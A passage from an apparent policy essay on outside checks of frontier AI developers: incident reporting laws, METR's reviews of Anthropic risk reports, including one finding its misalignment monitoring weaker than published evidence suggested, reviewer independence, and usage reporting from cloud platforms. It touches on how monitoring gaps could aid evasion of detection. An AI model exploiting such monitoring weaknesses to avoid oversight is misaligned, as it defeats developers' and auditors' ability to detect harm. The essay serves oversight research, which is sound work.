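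SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are valuable because outsiders have no other way to see internal use, but it is also the kind of use developers already know most about.

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Leading AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Unless the auditors' contracts say otherwise, an auditor hired by Anthropic could examine what the company receives from Bedrock but could not demand AWS's own records.

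A proposed federal bill would go further. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, independent verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own safety framework. The draft Transformer read would not require companies to act on the verifiers' advice, but a congressional aide said the version to be introduced would. In exchange, the bill would override state AI legislation for three years. For this problem, that would be a poor trade if it suspended state incident reporting without an equivalent replacement.

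Developers could require usage reports by contract, without waiting for legislation. Anthropic already makes human review by AWS staff a condition of offering its most capable models on Bedrock, and it could use the same contracts to require monthly counts of requests, flags and confirmed failures.

### What METR was shown

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk assessments show what an outside checker can add. When reviewing the assessment of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

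The review most relevant to monitoring is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, which covers part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

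Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

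A customer can learn from this that the hidden evidence was unfavourable, but not what it was. Anthropic has a good reason to keep it secret, because describing the gaps in its monitoring would help anyone trying to avoid detection. The customer still can't tell whether the weaknesses affect only Anthropic's own staff or also the product it is buying.

METR's agreement may also go out of date quickly. If a risk is low because the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, the next model needs a new assessment, though much of the evidence may carry over if the risk is low because monitoring works well.

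METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more evidence, including extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Any reviewer should insist on at least that, so that readers can tell whether the conclusion depends on the omitted information.

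The same review showed how a true statement can omit the most useful information. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Claims about use can mislead in the same way. "Less than half of our traffic is hidden" is true whether the hidden share is 5 or 49 per cent, so a reader should ask for the central estimate and its range.

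Neither of these autumn reviews covers the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractors' platforms. Both concern the company's arguments and internal evidence, not how customers use Claude.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff began receiving nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

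Critics doubt that this makes METR an effective check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

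The objection about authority seems right, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid. The team's size matters most for claims about use. Six people can examine how Anthropic samples its traffic and test a few routes, but they could not check every cloud platform and contractor, even if those companies gave them access.

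Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review part of the August report, according to The Next Web. The model could search the company's Slack channels, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They are useful leads for a human auditor, but a company's own model cannot independently verify the company's claims. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so by mid-August.

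A model's behaviour is easier to check when its weights are published. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can then run the model without permission and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. For closed models, outsiders can use the API or replay public chat data, though this introduces errors. None of these tests can verify what people use a model for.

### Incident databases

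A shared database of incidents would help most if it let investigators match cases from different sources. Suppose a developer receives 40 reports of its model recommending dangerous doses in one year, and a public database contains 30. Six cases appear in both. The developer therefore heard about 6 of the database's 30 cases, or 20 per cent. If it also heard about 20 per cent of all cases, the total is about

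40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two sources together contain only 64 different cases, so about 136 would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the sources are independent, which is doubtful here because a death that makes the news is likely to reach both the developer and the database. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The result is still more informative than 40 reports alone, provided the people matching the cases can verify that they involve the same model and fault.

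Matching needs details such as the date, the hospital, the product and the model version, and these could identify a patient. The database's operator could keep them private, do the matching itself and publish only the totals. Companies will also worry that a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law could keep reports filed promptly out of court, but a patient harmed by the software might then lose the best evidence of what happened. It would be fairer to protect only the report and leave the hospital's underlying records available to the patient.

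Companies already share some threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic says the forum announced plans in 2026 to include more organisations outside its membership. The forum can exchange technical signs of an attack quickly, but it cannot replace a public database because its members have little reason to publish figures that embarrass them all.

### Access for researchers

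The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw only group descriptions and counts, so they had to trust Anthropic to draw the sample and run the analysis correctly.

An auditor could test both the sampling and the analysis without reading anyone's conversations. To check the sampling, the auditor would choose random numbers, and the developer would have to use the conversations with those serial numbers. To check the analysis, the auditor would add 200 invented conversations on known topics before the software sorts the conversations. If 40 of the invented ones are about commercial leases and the software labels only 22 of those that way, the published share for leases is probably too low. The developer must not know which conversations are invented, and the auditor must subtract them from the final counts.

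This would cost a large developer little compared with running its models, but it could be a serious burden for a company with ten employees. A small company's user groups may also be too small to describe without exposing someone. A regulator could reasonably limit the requirement to developers with many millions of users. None of this would show how models are used through routes where the developer has no conversations to sample.

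### Reports from cloud platforms and wrappers

Measuring use through other companies' services requires reports from those companies. Tse and colleagues note that even developers that keep their models behind an API have only a narrow view of how people use them. Cloud platforms are the best place to start, because there are few of them and they already count requests for billing. Monthly request totals for each model would let the developer calculate what share of use it cannot see, without disclosing the content of any conversation.

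Reporting what the requests are about is harder because software has to read them. A platform could sort each request by topic as it arrives, add one to that topic's count and store nothing else. Its customers would still have to agree, and data-protection law may limit what the platform can do with health or legal records. Small counts would also need added noise to protect privacy.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection for wrapper companies. A legal-research firm might not want Anthropic to know how fast it is growing if Anthropic could launch a competing product. The firm could instead report to a regulator or an independent body that passes on only industry totals. Each total must cover at least three firms, and preferably many more, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn its rival's.

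A regulator could reduce the work for small firms by requiring only a random sample of them to report each year. Exempting them all would be simpler, but if 2,000 small wrappers account for 10 per cent of a model's use, that 10 per cent would go unmeasured. If the regulator instead chose 100 of them each year, any one firm would report about once in 20 years, and the regulator would still get a rough estimate for the whole group. It could also supply a short form and free software to do the counting, because a firm that has to build its own system is more likely to guess.

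Mandatory reports would not cover unauthorised relays or people who run downloaded models at home. For downloads, a regulator could ask hosting companies how much they use each published model to serve customers. That would measure some of the largest uses of open models without requiring hobbyists who run a copy on a laptop to report anything.
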